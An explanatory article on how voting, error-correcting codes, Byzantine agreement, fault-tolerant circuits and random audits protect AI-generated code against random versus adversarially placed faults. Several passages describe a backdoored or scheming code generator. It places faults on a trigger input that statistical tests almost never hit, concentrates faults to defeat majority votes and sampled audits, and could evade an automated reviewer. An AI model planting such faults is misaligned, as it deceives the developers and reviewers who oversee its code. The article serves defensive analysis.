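# Redundancy against random faults and against adversarially placed faults in generated code

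## What random and adversarial faults mean in generated code

Redundancy means building a system with more parts than it needs when everything works, so that it keeps working when some of them fail. In hardware, engineers may run three identical processors and take the majority output. In software, they may run several programs that different people wrote from one specification. The usual argument for redundancy is that if each part fails rarely and by chance, two parts will very rarely fail at once. AI systems now write a large share of new software, so someone, or the AI system itself, may have chosen where to put some of the defects. The usual argument does not cover deliberately placed defects, though redundancy may still give some protection against them.

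### Three versions and a vote

For example, a small program might receive three points in the plane and check whether they fit inside a circle of radius 6, and whether the third point lies within distance 3 of the infinite line through the first two. Three separately written versions, A, B and C, answer both questions, and a voter takes the majority answer to each. For the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), both correct answers are yes, because a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three points and the third point is about 1.96 from the line.

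Suppose A's circle function mistakenly computes the circle that passes through all three points, the circumcircle, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circumcircle here has radius 13, so A returns no. Suppose B's line function also has a mistake, and measures the distance to the segment between the first two points instead of to the line that extends it. That distance is about 5.1, so B returns no. Neither mistake changes the result of the vote. But if B's mistake is in the circle function too, the result is wrong.

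| Where the two mistakes lie | Circle: A, B, C | Majority | Line: A, B, C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's circle function, B's line function | no, yes, yes | yes (right) | yes, no, yes | yes (right) |
| A's circle function, B's circle function | no, no, yes | no (wrong) | yes, yes, yes | yes (right) |

In both rows, versions A and B each have one mistake that turns a yes into a no. The rows differ only in where B's mistake is. If there were fifteen such functions and one mistake were placed at random in each version, both mistakes would fall in the same function one time in fifteen, while an adversary who wanted them in the same function would put them there every time.

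In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found both mistakes in programs that AI coding agents had written for the Launch Interceptor Program. Researchers first used this missile-defence exercise, which has fifteen geometric conditions, to study redundant software in the 1980s.

The first row is safe only because the voter compares answers question by question. Suppose each version combined its two answers into one ("launch if both are yes") and passed only that to the voter. A would return no because of the circle, B would return no because of the line, and they would outvote C even though they made different mistakes. Ron and colleagues use this stricter count, in which a three-version unit fails on an input when at least two of its versions produce any wrong output for it.

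### The terms

Here, a *fault* is a defect in a program or component, and a *failure* is the wrong output it causes on some input. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), add a term between these, the *error*, for the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. They call a fault dormant until some input activates it. A's circle fault is dormant on every acute triangle, because there the circumcircle is the smallest enclosing circle. On an obtuse triangle, it produces a wrong answer only when the permitted radius lies between half the longest side and the circumradius (5 and 13 in the example). Every fault has a set of inputs on which it causes a failure. Two faults in different versions defeat a vote on the inputs their sets share. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several redundant parts fail on the same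 input, by accident or by design.

Voting comes in two forms. *Triple modular redundancy* means running three copies or versions of a program and taking the majority output. *N-version programming* means writing several programs separately from one specification and voting on their outputs. Three identical copies help when a processor breaks, but not when the program has a fault, since every copy contains it. Avižienis and colleagues therefore require separate designs for repeatable software faults. Redundancy also includes *monitors*, which check a program's text or behaviour and raise an alarm, and *fallbacks*, simpler programs that take over when the main one misbehaves.

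A *fault model* is an assumption about how many faults there are, where they are and how they behave, and every guarantee in this field depends on one.

The *code generator* is the language model, coding agent or compiler that writes the program. A coding agent is a language model that also runs tools and edits files on its own. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. Google said in April that AI wrote 75% of its new code and that human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes) in September, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra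 4 million CPU* (2026).

A *trusted part* is a component that the guarantee assumes is correct and that the code generator did not write or influence. In the example, the voter and the compiler that builds all three versions must both be trusted parts. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. If a team lets one agent write the voter and all three versions, the team depends on that agent completely, even if nobody decided that it should.

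### Four ways for faults to fall

Faults are *random* when chance alone determines where they occur, independently of one another and of the defences. This model suits hardware, where engineers run identical channels on the assumption that components wear out separately. If each of three parts fails on a given input with a small probability *p*, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3*p*². Much of the usual case for voting depends on this probability being so small.

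Contrary to this model, faults in programs can be *correlated* even when nobody intends it, because the versions share a specification, and versions from language models probably share much of their training data too. Ron and colleagues had agents write the Launch Interceptor Program in Pascal, Python and Rust. The circle mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agents, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Another shared problem came from unclear wording in the specification, which could mean that a program should compare an angle with π − ε or that it should compare the rest of the full turn with π + ε. The two tests agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification prescribes a comparison routine that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, with a tolerance relative to their size, so the tests can give different results in close cases.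 A fourth or fifth version written from the same unclear sentence may only add votes for the same misreading.

Testing also selects which faults remain, because it leaves those on inputs the tests did not reach. Ron and colleagues admitted 48 programs to their main experiment after each had passed 200 randomly drawn cases. When they ran the same programs on a million further cases, 21 of the 48 failed at least once, and 18 of those failed on between 100 and 1,000 cases. This is roughly as expected, since a program that fails on 400 cases in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, whereas a program that fails on one case in twenty has a chance of less than one in 25,000. The tests therefore remove faults that show up often and leave the ones that show up rarely. An agent that keeps editing its program until the visible tests pass does some of this filtering before anyone else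 runs the program.

Even when nobody has planted a fault, the assurance gained from passing tests depends on the *demand profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that a program meets in testing or in use. If the profile is the same in both, a fault that survives testing is probably rare in use as well. If the profiles differ, an input that the tests would draw once in a million times may occur every day in use. And if all the versions passed the same tests, their remaining faults all lie outside the same tested inputs, which is another reason the faults may overlap.

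In the *adversarial* case, an opponent who knows the defences chooses both where the faults lie and what they do. Suppose this opponent writes A and B and needs the circle answer to be wrong on one occasion. The opponent can make both circle functions correct except when the first coordinate equals one particular 64-bit number. If testers drew that coordinate uniformly from all 64-bit patterns, a million tests would hit the number with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion, so both versions would look excellent in statistical testing. The opponent or an accomplice can then supply the number in use, which is certain to cause the failure.

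A low failure rate in testing carries over to use only if an opponent cannot influence the inputs. The multiplication behind 3*p*² does not apply either, because the faults were not placed at random. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that probabilistic evaluation of security against intentional faults had no widely accepted basis. They also noted that the specifications of some fault-tolerant systems, such as those in aerospace, list the types and numbers of faults the system must survive. A requirement of that kind ("correct whenever at most one version is wrong") does not depend on probabilities, and it can hold against an opponent if something limits the opponent to one version.

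### Place and effect

A fault's place is the version and function that contain it and the set of inputs on which it causes failures. Its effect is the wrong output it produces there. An opponent may control one without the other, and it matters which one.

If the circle function in the example returned the smallest radius instead of a yes or no, the right answer would be 5. If A returns 13 and B returns 9, the three outputs all differ, so the voter finds no majority and can stop and raise an alarm. If A and B both return 13, the system delivers 13 without an alarm. An opponent who can make two versions fail on the same input can therefore stop the system, but must also make their wrong outputs match to get a wrong answer through undetected. Yes-or-no outputs remove this safeguard, because only one wrong answer is possible and any two versions that fail together will agree.

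The opposite mixture also occurs, as when a chip breaks at a random moment and then sends different values to different neighbours. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine fault*, meaning that the faulty part may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for failures that different users perceive differently. A Byzantine fault model doesn't restrict what faulty parts do, but it usually limits how many there can be. Whether an opponent or chance picked those parts is a separate assumption, which authors do not always state.

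Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between two ways a fault model can be wrong. A failed component may not behave as the designers assumed, which is a mistake about effects, or components that the designers assumed would fail independently may fail together, which is a mistake about where faults occur. They add that assuming the worst about effects requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable.

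### What an opponent knows and controls

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen input or condition, called the *trigger*. It can be in a program, like the 64-bit number above, or in the code generator. In a generator, the trigger is something in the request or its surroundings, and the hidden behaviour is writing faulty code. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a generator has to make most of the choices beforehand. They may know how software teams generally test and review code, but usually will not know the voter or the test suite of the project where the trigger eventually appears.

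*Scheming* means an AI system covertly pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. A scheming generator could see the specification, and perhaps the tests and the monitor's source code, and choose a fault to suit them as it wrote the code. Older fault categories do not quite cover this case. Avižienis and colleagues list human developers and development tools as separate sources of faults and mention malicious objectives only for the humans. A backdoored model still fits because the malicious objective belongs to a person, but a scheming model would be a tool with its own objective.

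For either kind of opponent, three questions decide most of what it can achieve.

The protection redundancy gives against an adversary depends on how many versions the adversary controls. A backdoored model that writes one version of three controls only one vote. If it writes all three, a trigger in the shared specification affects every version. Using models from different vendors helps only if the same poisoned data did not get into the training of several of them. Separate runs of a scheming model offer less protection than they seem to, because copies reading the same specification might choose the same place for a fault without communicating. Even control of a single version can be enough. If B already contains the accidental circle fault and an adversary writing A knows about it, the adversary only has to make A fail on the same inputs.

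The usual measure of a monitor is its *coverage*, the share of faults from a stated distribution that it detects. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This estimate measures coverage of accidental bugs that had already slipped past earlier checks. It does not apply to faults designed to evade the reviewer, which would come from a different distribution. Since Claude also writes most of the code, a single backdoor could in principle affect both author and reviewer. The estimate is not evidence for or against that possibility.

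The harm an adversary can do depends on whether it controls the tests or knows them in advance. Ron and colleagues gave their agents fifteen worked examples and drew the 200 acceptance cases separately. An adversary that knew all 200 cases could write a program that passes them all and fails on any other inputs the adversary chooses. One that didn't know them would have to keep failures rare, but could still use the single-number trick. If the code generator also writes the tests, a pass shows only that its code and its tests agree.

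Researchers have deliberately trained backdoored models as experiments, which shows that a code generator can place faults on purpose but not that the generators in ordinary use do so. The faults that Ron and colleagues traced look like ordinary mistakes in geometry and different readings of an unclear specification. Often, reading the code will not reveal whether a fault was deliberate, because the circle mistake is the same few lines whether its author misremembered some geometry or wanted the answer to be wrong.

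## Proofs about votes, codes and circuits under the two fault models

Readers often can't tell from a program whether someone planted a fault in it, so the most useful guarantees hold either way. Several such guarantees ensure a correct result as long as no more than a stated number of parts are wrong, whichever parts those are. Guarantees against random faults give a probability instead, and they usually look much better for the same amount of redundancy.

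### A vote among three

If three versions fail independently, each with probability *p* on a given input, exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three fail with probability *p*³. If the voter never fails and either event defeats the vote, the vote fails with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about one input in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single version. With five versions, the vote fails on about one input in 100,000.

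If an opponent puts one fault in each of two versions so that both return the same wrong answer on the same input, the vote always fails on that input, however small *p* is.

A vote among 2*f* + 1 versions gives the right answer whenever at most *f* of them are wrong on that input, whether the faults are random or chosen by an adversary. At *p* = 0.01, going from three versions to thirteen cuts the chance that random faults defeat the vote from 3 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100 billion. It also means an adversary must make seven versions wrong instead of two. That helps if different people wrote the versions, but if one code generator wrote all thirteen, spoiling seven may be no harder than spoiling two.

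### Codes and minimum distance

An error-correcting code extends voting to many bits at once. Sender and receiver agree on a list of permitted words, the codewords, and the sender transmits only those. The code's *minimum distance*, *d*, is the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ. Repeating a bit three times gives the codewords 000 and 111, so *d* is 3, and decoding is a majority vote.

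Suppose any two codewords differ in at least *d* places, and an opponent changes *t* symbols of one of them. The received word differs from the original in *t* places and from every other codeword in at least *d* − *t* places. If *t* is smaller than *d* − *t*, the original is the nearest codeword, and the receiver recovers it by picking the nearest. So the code corrects up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, whether they occur at random or an opponent places them.

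With more errors than that, the opponent can start from one of two codewords exactly *d* apart and change enough of the places where they differ to make the result at least as close to the other. A receiver that raises an alarm instead of correcting can still detect up to *d* − 1 changes, since turning one codeword into another takes at least *d*.

How much does it cost to defend against chosen errors rather than random ones? The *rate* of a code is the share of the transmitted bits that carries data, so threefold repetition has rate 1/3. To compare rates one needs the binary entropy function,

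*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

There are roughly 2 to the power *nH*(*p*) ways to choose *pn* places out of *n*, so *H*(*p*) measures how many error patterns there are.

If each bit flips at random with probability *p*, Shannon's 1948 theorem allows any rate below 1 − *H*(*p*). The receiver can get any of 2ⁿ words. Each codeword needs its own set of about 2 to the power *nH*(*p*) of them to cover the likely error patterns, so about 2 to the power *n*(1 − *H*(*p*)) codewords fit. These sets may overlap slightly, because the receiver only has to be right for nearly all error patterns.

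An opponent who may flip any *pn* bits can aim for any overlap between the sets, so the sets must not overlap, and codewords must differ in more than 2*pn* places. To find such codewords by the Gilbert–Varshamov argument, we pick any word, cross out every word within 2*pn* places of it (about 2 to the power *nH*(2*p*) words), pick another from what remains, and repeat. This can continue for at least about 2 to the power *n*(1 − *H*(2*p*)) picks, which guarantees a code of rate about 1 − *H*(2*p*).

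At *p* = 0.05, *H*(0.05) is about 0.29 and *H*(0.10) about 0.47, so the rates are 0.71 against random errors and 0.53 against chosen ones. Sending 1,000 bits of data therefore takes about 1,400 transmitted bits in the random case and 1,880 in the chosen case, about a third more. The true increase may be smaller, since 0.53 is only the rate the argument guarantees and nobody knows the best possible rate. The increase gets larger as *p* grows. When a quarter of the bits are wrong, the rate is still 0.19 against random errors but zero against chosen ones. Sender and receiver can recover some of the difference if they share a secret that the opponent lacks.

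So a manageable amount of redundancy can protect data on a wire from an adversary who can flip 5% of the bits. This calculation assumes the 5% limit, which the adversary's limited access to the wire may enforce. It is harder to say what would enforce a similar limit on a code generator.

### Agreement without a trusted voter

So far, the voter and the receiver have both been trusted. Distributed systems often have no trusted component, so their replicas (copies of a program on separate machines) must agree on a value by exchanging messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 replicas if *f* of them may be Byzantine.

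Three replicas cannot tolerate one Byzantine fault. Suppose replica A receives a sensor reading and sends it to B and C, which then forward to each other what A sent. B gets a 1 from A, but C reports that A sent it a 0. If C is faulty and misreported a 1, B must settle on 1, the correct reading. If A is faulty, it may have sent 1 to B and 0 to C. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must settle on 1 in both. In the second case, C has a 0 from A and a reported 1 from B, so by the same reasoning it must settle on 0, and the two working replicas disagree.

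A fourth replica, D, fixes this. B, C and D each take the majority of three values: the one A sent and the two that the others report. If A is faulty, all three work from the same three values and reach the same majority. If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct values out of three. Splitting 3*f* replicas into three groups of *f* extends the impossibility argument to larger systems.

The argument assumes that replicas cannot sign messages. Signatures can reduce the number of replicas needed if messages arrive on time, but a network with unpredictable delays still requires 3*f* + 1, for a different reason. A replica cannot wait for all *n* answers, because *f* may never come, so it must act on *n* − *f*. The replicas that have not answered may be working but slow, in which case *f* of the answers received may be malicious. The correct answers outnumber the malicious ones only if *n*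 − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

With a trusted voter, 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, provided they all receive the same input. Each replica sends one answer to the voter, so a faulty replica cannot send conflicting answers to different recipients, and the *f* + 1 correct answers outvote the *f* wrong ones.

Both results hold however maliciously the faulty versions behave, but both assume a limit *f* on the number of faults, and a shared author can break that assumption. Suppose three vendors' models each write three versions, and a trusted voter counts the nine votes. One malicious vendor controls three votes and is outvoted, but two control six and win, so the nine versions tolerate only one malicious vendor. Three versions, one from each vendor, would tolerate the same number. Without a trusted voter, nine replicas tolerate only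 two Byzantine faults, so one malicious vendor with three replicas exceeds the limit. In both results, *f* must count everything that one author can make fail together.

### An assumption written down

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption, which designers of voting systems for language models often leave implicit. Its system breaks an office task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps. It sends each step to several agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes the answer from the largest group. The paper treats model errors as "incorrect but not adversarial" and concludes that the system needs only 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1.

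The conclusion is right, though for a different reason. They call the errors crash faults, but a crashed part stops answering, whereas a model that returns a wrong total is still answering. The number 2*f* + 1 is enough because a central judge counts the answers. It would also be enough for malicious models if the judge were trustworthy and at most *f* models were malicious. The non-adversarial assumption instead gives a reason to expect that few models will be wrong together.

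The whole calculation depends on that expectation. Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent, that each agent is right more than half the time, and that wrong agents rarely give the same answer. They bound the chance of identical wrong answers by one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so the bound is 1, which places no limit on that chance.

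With a 5% error rate per agent, they calculate an overall error rate of 0.116% for five agents and, for thirteen, 3.4 per million, which is the Six Sigma target in manufacturing. Their appendix says these rates follow from the binomial formula for independent errors, but that formula gives about 1 per million for thirteen agents.

They also estimated that errors in different model families have a correlation of 0.08. In their formula for correlated errors, all the agents succeed or fail together with probability 0.08 and are otherwise independent. This gives 0.08 × 0.05, or about 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. They report that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target, but solving their equation gives no tolerable correlation for eleven agents and about 0.00005 for thirteen.

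An opponent would need only three matching wrong answers from the first five agents to win the vote. Under the published algorithm, the system starts with five agents by default and stops once 60% of the answers agree, so the other eight agents would never run. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct systematic errors that all the agents share. A backdoor common to several models would let an attacker trigger such errors at will.

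### Circuits whose gates fail by chance

A code protects data in storage or in transit, but a program also has to change its data, and the parts that change and correct the data can fail too. Theorists study this problem with *circuits*, which are networks of gates that each compute a function of a few bits. Any program that runs for a bounded time on inputs of a fixed size has an equivalent circuit.

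John von Neumann started the subject in work from 1952, published in 1956. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying copies of the same bit. The circuit performs each operation on all the copies and then passes them through a correcting stage, where gates compare copies and restore the majority value. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes this alternation of computing and correcting as the hallmark of his construction. As stated in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (Pippenger and McCann, 2007), his theorem is that for any error probability one is willing to accept, circuits can tolerate some rate of independent gate faults that does not depend on circuit size.

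*Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (2018) notes that if each gate flips its output with probability *p*, no circuit can guarantee a correct answer with probability above 1 − *p*. The circuit's answer is the output of its last gate, which can also flip.

A computation that needs *L* perfect gates needs at most on the order of *L* log *L* unreliable ones. Roughly, the chance that a bundle loses its majority falls exponentially with its width, so a width proportional to log *L* is enough to protect all *L* bundles. Gál proved in *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* that some functions, including the parity of *n* bits, require the extra logarithmic factor.

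### Random places, chosen effects

Von Neumann also suggested a harsher model, which Pippenger and McCann adopt. Chance decides which gates have faults, and then an adversary who knows the input and the location of every fault decides which of those gates give a wrong output. Pippenger and McCann give several reasons for studying this model. Real gates do not fail with exactly equal probabilities and complete independence, and the model makes results somewhat less dependent on those assumptions. It also prevents a circuit from using its own noise as a source of random numbers, and it makes some proofs easier.

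Giving the adversary control over the effects of faults changes the analysis surprisingly little. In a network of majority votes, changing an input from right to wrong can never change an output from wrong to right. The adversary's best strategy is therefore to make every faulty part give the wrong value every time, which reduces the analysis to an ordinary probability calculation. For tree-shaped networks, Pippenger and McCann prove that majority voting can preserve a stored bit at any fault rate below one half, but the votes have to be large. At a fault rate of 40%, their bound requires about 600 neighbours per vote and guarantees an error probability of at most 45%.

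The more relevant result for software is about how long faults last. Andrei Toom devised a rule in which each cell of a square grid repeatedly takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The grid can store a bit forever if faults are brief and rare, even when an adversary controls their effects. McCann showed that it cannot do so if some cells are permanently faulty, however few they are, but a three-dimensional version can. A defect in a program is permanent in this sense because it is present every time the program runs.

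In other models, the opponent chooses where faults occur but, unlike someone who writes faulty code, has limited control over their effects. A short-circuited gate outputs one of its own inputs, so an AND or OR gate can give a wrong output only when its inputs differ. *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* describes earlier constructions for circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. These constructions work even if an opponent short-circuits nearly a sixth of the gates on every path from input to output.

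### When the opponent chooses the places

An opponent who can corrupt any gate will corrupt the last one. Anna Gál and Mario Szegedy (1995) avoided this by arranging the gates in levels and letting the opponent corrupt only a small constant fraction of each level. If the fraction is one in a thousand, the opponent cannot corrupt any gate in a level with fewer than a thousand gates, so the final levels, which are small, are in effect trusted.

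They also had to relax what counts as a correct answer. If the opponent can alter some of the input, no circuit can distinguish 500 ones among 1,000 bits from 499. In their *loose computation* of a function, the circuit must output 1 wherever the function is 1, but must output 0 only where the function is 0 on both that input and every nearby one. Under this definition, Gál gives circuits for every function that depends only on the number of ones in its input, such as a majority or a threshold. The size of these circuits is proportional to the number of inputs, which is within a constant factor of what is possible without faults.

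She shows that an efficient method of this kind for functions in general would solve a famously hard problem, deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's *n* variables makes it true. She builds a circuit that outputs 1 if the formula is true and *n*² additional inputs are all 1, makes it tolerant to changes in a small fraction of its inputs, and runs it on all ones. If some setting makes the formula true, an opponent could have switched the *n* variables to that setting, since *n* is a tiny fraction of *n*² + *n*. The circuit must output 1 on the altered input and, because it tolerates the change, on the original too. If no setting works, it outputs 0. One run therefore answers the question, so an efficient way to build such circuits would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

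Encoding the input first avoids this, because a few changes to the encoded input can then be corrected. But the encoding has to be independent of the function. Romashchenko (2005), in *Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes*, points out that otherwise the encoder could include the answer, making the problem trivial. Gál and Szegedy's general construction, however, let the encoding depend on the circuit.

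### Why repeating each bit fails

Von Neumann's bundles are a poor defence against adversarially placed errors. Suppose a computation has 1,000 bits and the circuit holds a bundle of 1,001 copies of each, about a million copies in total. If each copy flips at random with probability 0.1, about 100,000 copies are wrong, but the chance that any of the 1,000 majority votes is wrong is still negligible. An adversary can reverse any one bit, possibly the only one that matters, by flipping 501 of its copies. That is about 1/200 as many errors as in the random case.

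Repeating the whole computation is better than repeating each bit. *Circuit-to-Hamiltonian from tensor networks and fault tolerance* (2023) observes that if a circuit runs *k* times in parallel, each error affects at most one run, so most runs stay error-free if there are fewer than *k*/2 errors. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, the recipe requires 10 billion runs to survive as many errors as the square root of the total number of gates.

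A joint encoding avoids the weak spot of the bundles because it doesn't store any bit in only a small group of places. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be encoded together using arithmetic modulo 7. Exactly one straight line has the value 3 at *x* = 1 and 5 at *x* = 2, namely 2*x* + 1. The codeword consists of the line's values at *x* = 1 to 6, which are 3, 5, 0, 2, 4 and 6. Two different lines agree in at most one place, so any two codewords differ in at least five of the six places, and the code corrects any two errors. Storing each number three times also takes six symbols, but two errors in the copies of the 3 destroy it.

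This is a small Reed–Solomon code. A Reed–Solomon code stores *k* numbers as *n* values of a polynomial of degree below *k*, and its minimum distance is *n* − *k* + 1. A circuit can compute on the encoded numbers directly. Adding or multiplying two codewords place by place adds or multiplies the underlying numbers, so an error in one place stays in that place.

Multiplication, however, raises the degree. The product of two lines is a parabola, so in the example the minimum distance drops from 5 to 4, and the code then corrects only one error. Multiplying two such parabolas lowers the distance to 2, and the code then corrects none. The circuit has to reduce the degree before this happens, but that step mixes places together and can spread errors.

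### The 2026 theorem

In *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, a 2026 paper for the FOCS conference on the theory of computing, Anshu, Golowich and colleagues solve this by arranging the symbols in an array of many dimensions, in which every line along every axis is a Reed–Solomon codeword. After a multiplication, the circuit lowers the degree one axis at a time, and between these steps it corrects errors, also one axis at a time. A single new error can spoil a line while the circuit is re-encoding it, but the lines that cross it in other directions contain enough correct symbols to repair the damage. Daniel Spielman used a two-dimensional array in 1996. Anshu and colleagues let the number of dimensions grow with the size of the computation, which raises the number of errors the circuit can tolerate.

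Their theorem holds even if an opponent corrupts a different set of symbols after every time step, with full knowledge of the circuit and the data. If the circuit holds *N* symbols, the opponent may corrupt up to *N*/*g* of them per step, where *g* is 2 to the power *c*(log *N*)^(2/3) for some constant *c*. The number of symbols and the running time each grow by a factor of the same form. The tolerated share, 1/*g*, shrinks as *N* grows, but more slowly than any fixed negative power of *N*.

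| Scheme | Errors it survives | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's bundles, random faults | a small fixed probability per gate | factor of about log *L* |
| Repeating each bit, chosen errors | fewer than half the copies of one bit, per step | number of copies |
| Spielman, chosen errors | at most about the fourth root of *N*, per step | a power of the logarithm |
| Romashchenko, chosen errors | a small constant fraction, per step | exponential |
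| Anshu and colleagues, chosen errors | *N*/*g*, per step | factor of the form *g* |

Romashchenko's construction tolerates the most faults, but its circuit for *n* bits has at least 2ⁿ processors, too many to build for even a hundred bits. His paper uses the same encoded inputs for both fault models, so the two can be compared directly. Against random faults, the construction needs less than a logarithmic increase in size.

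How good *N*/*g* is in practice depends on *c*, which the informal statement of the theorem does not specify. For a circuit of about a billion symbols, with logarithms to base 2, *c* = 1 would allow the opponent about one symbol in 800 at every step, while *c* = 3 would allow about two symbols in total. The theorem describes what happens as computations grow and is not an engineering specification.

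Anshu and colleagues also prove a version that only detects errors. Either the output is nearly right, or many designated check symbols become nonzero, so the user knows something went wrong. This version tolerates a larger share of errors, 1 divided by a power of log *N*. A quantum follow-up, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Adversarial Errors* (2026), also has to drop the traditional practice of encoding each unit of data in its own block, because an opponent could corrupt a whole block.

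The input must arrive already encoded. If a bit of the input is stored in only one place, the opponent can flip it before the first gate reads it, and the circuit will then compute correctly on the wrong input. The output has the same problem, so the circuit delivers it in encoded form, possibly with some errors. A trusted part outside the circuit has to encode the input and decode the output.

The theorem covers corruption of a correctly compiled circuit, but not a malicious author of the original circuit. In the definition Anshu and colleagues use, the circuit carries out each step correctly and the opponent then alters some of the symbols. The theorem guarantees that the result matches what the original circuit would have computed. If a code generator wrote a backdoor into the original, the compiled version reproduces the backdoor and tolerates errors in it as it does everywhere else.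 The theorem also does not cover a malicious compiler, which need not produce a fault-tolerant circuit.

An opponent who tampers with a few gates after the circuit is finished can corrupt only the few symbols that those gates output at each step, and the theorem tolerates that up to its limit. The limit would be relevant to an agent allowed to edit a small part of a large system that someone else had written and compiled. But a count of later corruptions can't describe what an agent can do if it writes the whole program.

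## What a random audit proves when faults may be concentrated

A guarantee that holds up to a certain number of faults is useful only if there is reason to believe the code has no more than that. When one code generator writes a whole program, the design provides no such reason, but an auditor can get one by inspecting a random sample of the finished code. The sample gives an upper bound on the number of faults, wherever an opponent has put them. With a sample of practical size, however, that bound is usually higher than the number of faults a voting system can tolerate.

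### Thirty faults in 3,000 modules

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions, each computed by three separately written modules whose outputs go to a trusted voter. That makes 3,000 modules in 1,000 triples. An auditor draws modules at random, without repeats, and an inspector reads each one. For now, assume the inspector always recognises a faulty module.

If an auditor inspects 284 of the 3000 modules at random and finds no faults, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 30 are faulty. To derive this number, suppose exactly 30 are faulty and the auditor draws *u* modules. Any one faulty module stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *u*/3000, so all 30 stay out with probability of about (1 − *u*/3000)³⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives 1 − *u*/3000 ≈ 0.905, so *u* is about 285. The exact figure is 284 because the auditor never draws the same module twice. With more than 30 faulty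 modules, a clean sample is even less likely.

This calculation is standard in election audits, where officials compare machine counts with paper ballots in randomly chosen precincts. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, assume an adversary who corrupts just enough precincts to change the result. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a version simple enough for a pocket calculator, *n*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)), where *n* is the number of items and *b* is the number of bad ones to rule out. This formula also gives about 285 here.

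The only randomness in the calculation is the auditor's draw. Every set of 30 modules is equally likely to be missed by the sample, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing one set over another.

The 95% means that if 30 or more modules are faulty, at most one audit in twenty comes back clean. It is not the probability that a codebase with a clean audit has fewer than 30 faulty modules, because that probability also depends on where the code came from. If nine in ten codebases from some source had 30 faulty modules and the rest had none, about 31% of those with clean audits would have 30 faulty modules.

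### What thirty faults can do

A triple counts as broken if at least two of its modules are faulty. This is pessimistic for accidental faults, which may cause failures on different inputs, but an opponent can make the failures occur on the same inputs. If 30 faults fall at random among the 3,000 modules, they break about 0.3 triples on average, and the chance that they break none is roughly three in four. An opponent who places the same 30 faults two to a triple breaks 15 triples. Strictly, the clean audit allows for 29 faults, which is enough to break 14.

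The opponent may need to break only one triple, which takes two faults. A random sample of 285 modules misses both faults 82% of the time. To rule out two faulty modules with 95% confidence, the auditor must inspect about 2,330 modules, more than three quarters of the codebase, and find no faults.

Larger votes require more inspections. With five modules per function, an opponent needs three faults to break a vote but can place them among 5,000 modules, and ruling out three faults takes about 3,160 inspections. As the votes grow, the number of inspections approaches 6,000, because an opponent who concentrates on one function out of 1,000 never needs to spoil much more than one module in 2,000.

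The auditor can do better by checking each triple instead of estimating the total number of faults. If the auditor reads any two modules in every triple and finds all 2,000 clean, no triple can contain more than one faulty module. This conclusion is certain rather than 95% likely, and it holds even if the opponent knew which modules the auditor would read, but it requires reading two thirds of the code.

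### Matching the sample to the redundancy

Suppose a different design gives the right result when up to 1% of its 3,000 modules are faulty, wherever they are. The same 285 inspections are enough. If 30 or more modules are faulty, the audit will probably find one, and if fewer are faulty, the design tolerates them. An opponent has at most a 5% chance of both breaking the system and passing the audit.

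An auditor can therefore rely on a sampling bound on the number of faults only if the redundancy tolerates that many faults in any arrangement. To choose a sample size, the auditor must find the smallest number of faults that could break the design, then sample enough modules to rule out that many. For the voted triples that number is two, although 30 randomly placed faults would usually do no harm.

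Election auditors calculate this number from the margin of victory. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, the winner leads by 1% in a county with 400 equal precincts, and the adversary will switch at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. Switching 20% changes a precinct's margin by 40 percentage points, so a false result requires at least 10 corrupt precincts, and auditors must sample 103 precincts to rule out that many. A rule such as "audit 1%" is set without this calculation. Applied to the 3,000 modules, it would require 30 inspections, which would find at least one of 30 faulty modules only about 26% of the time.

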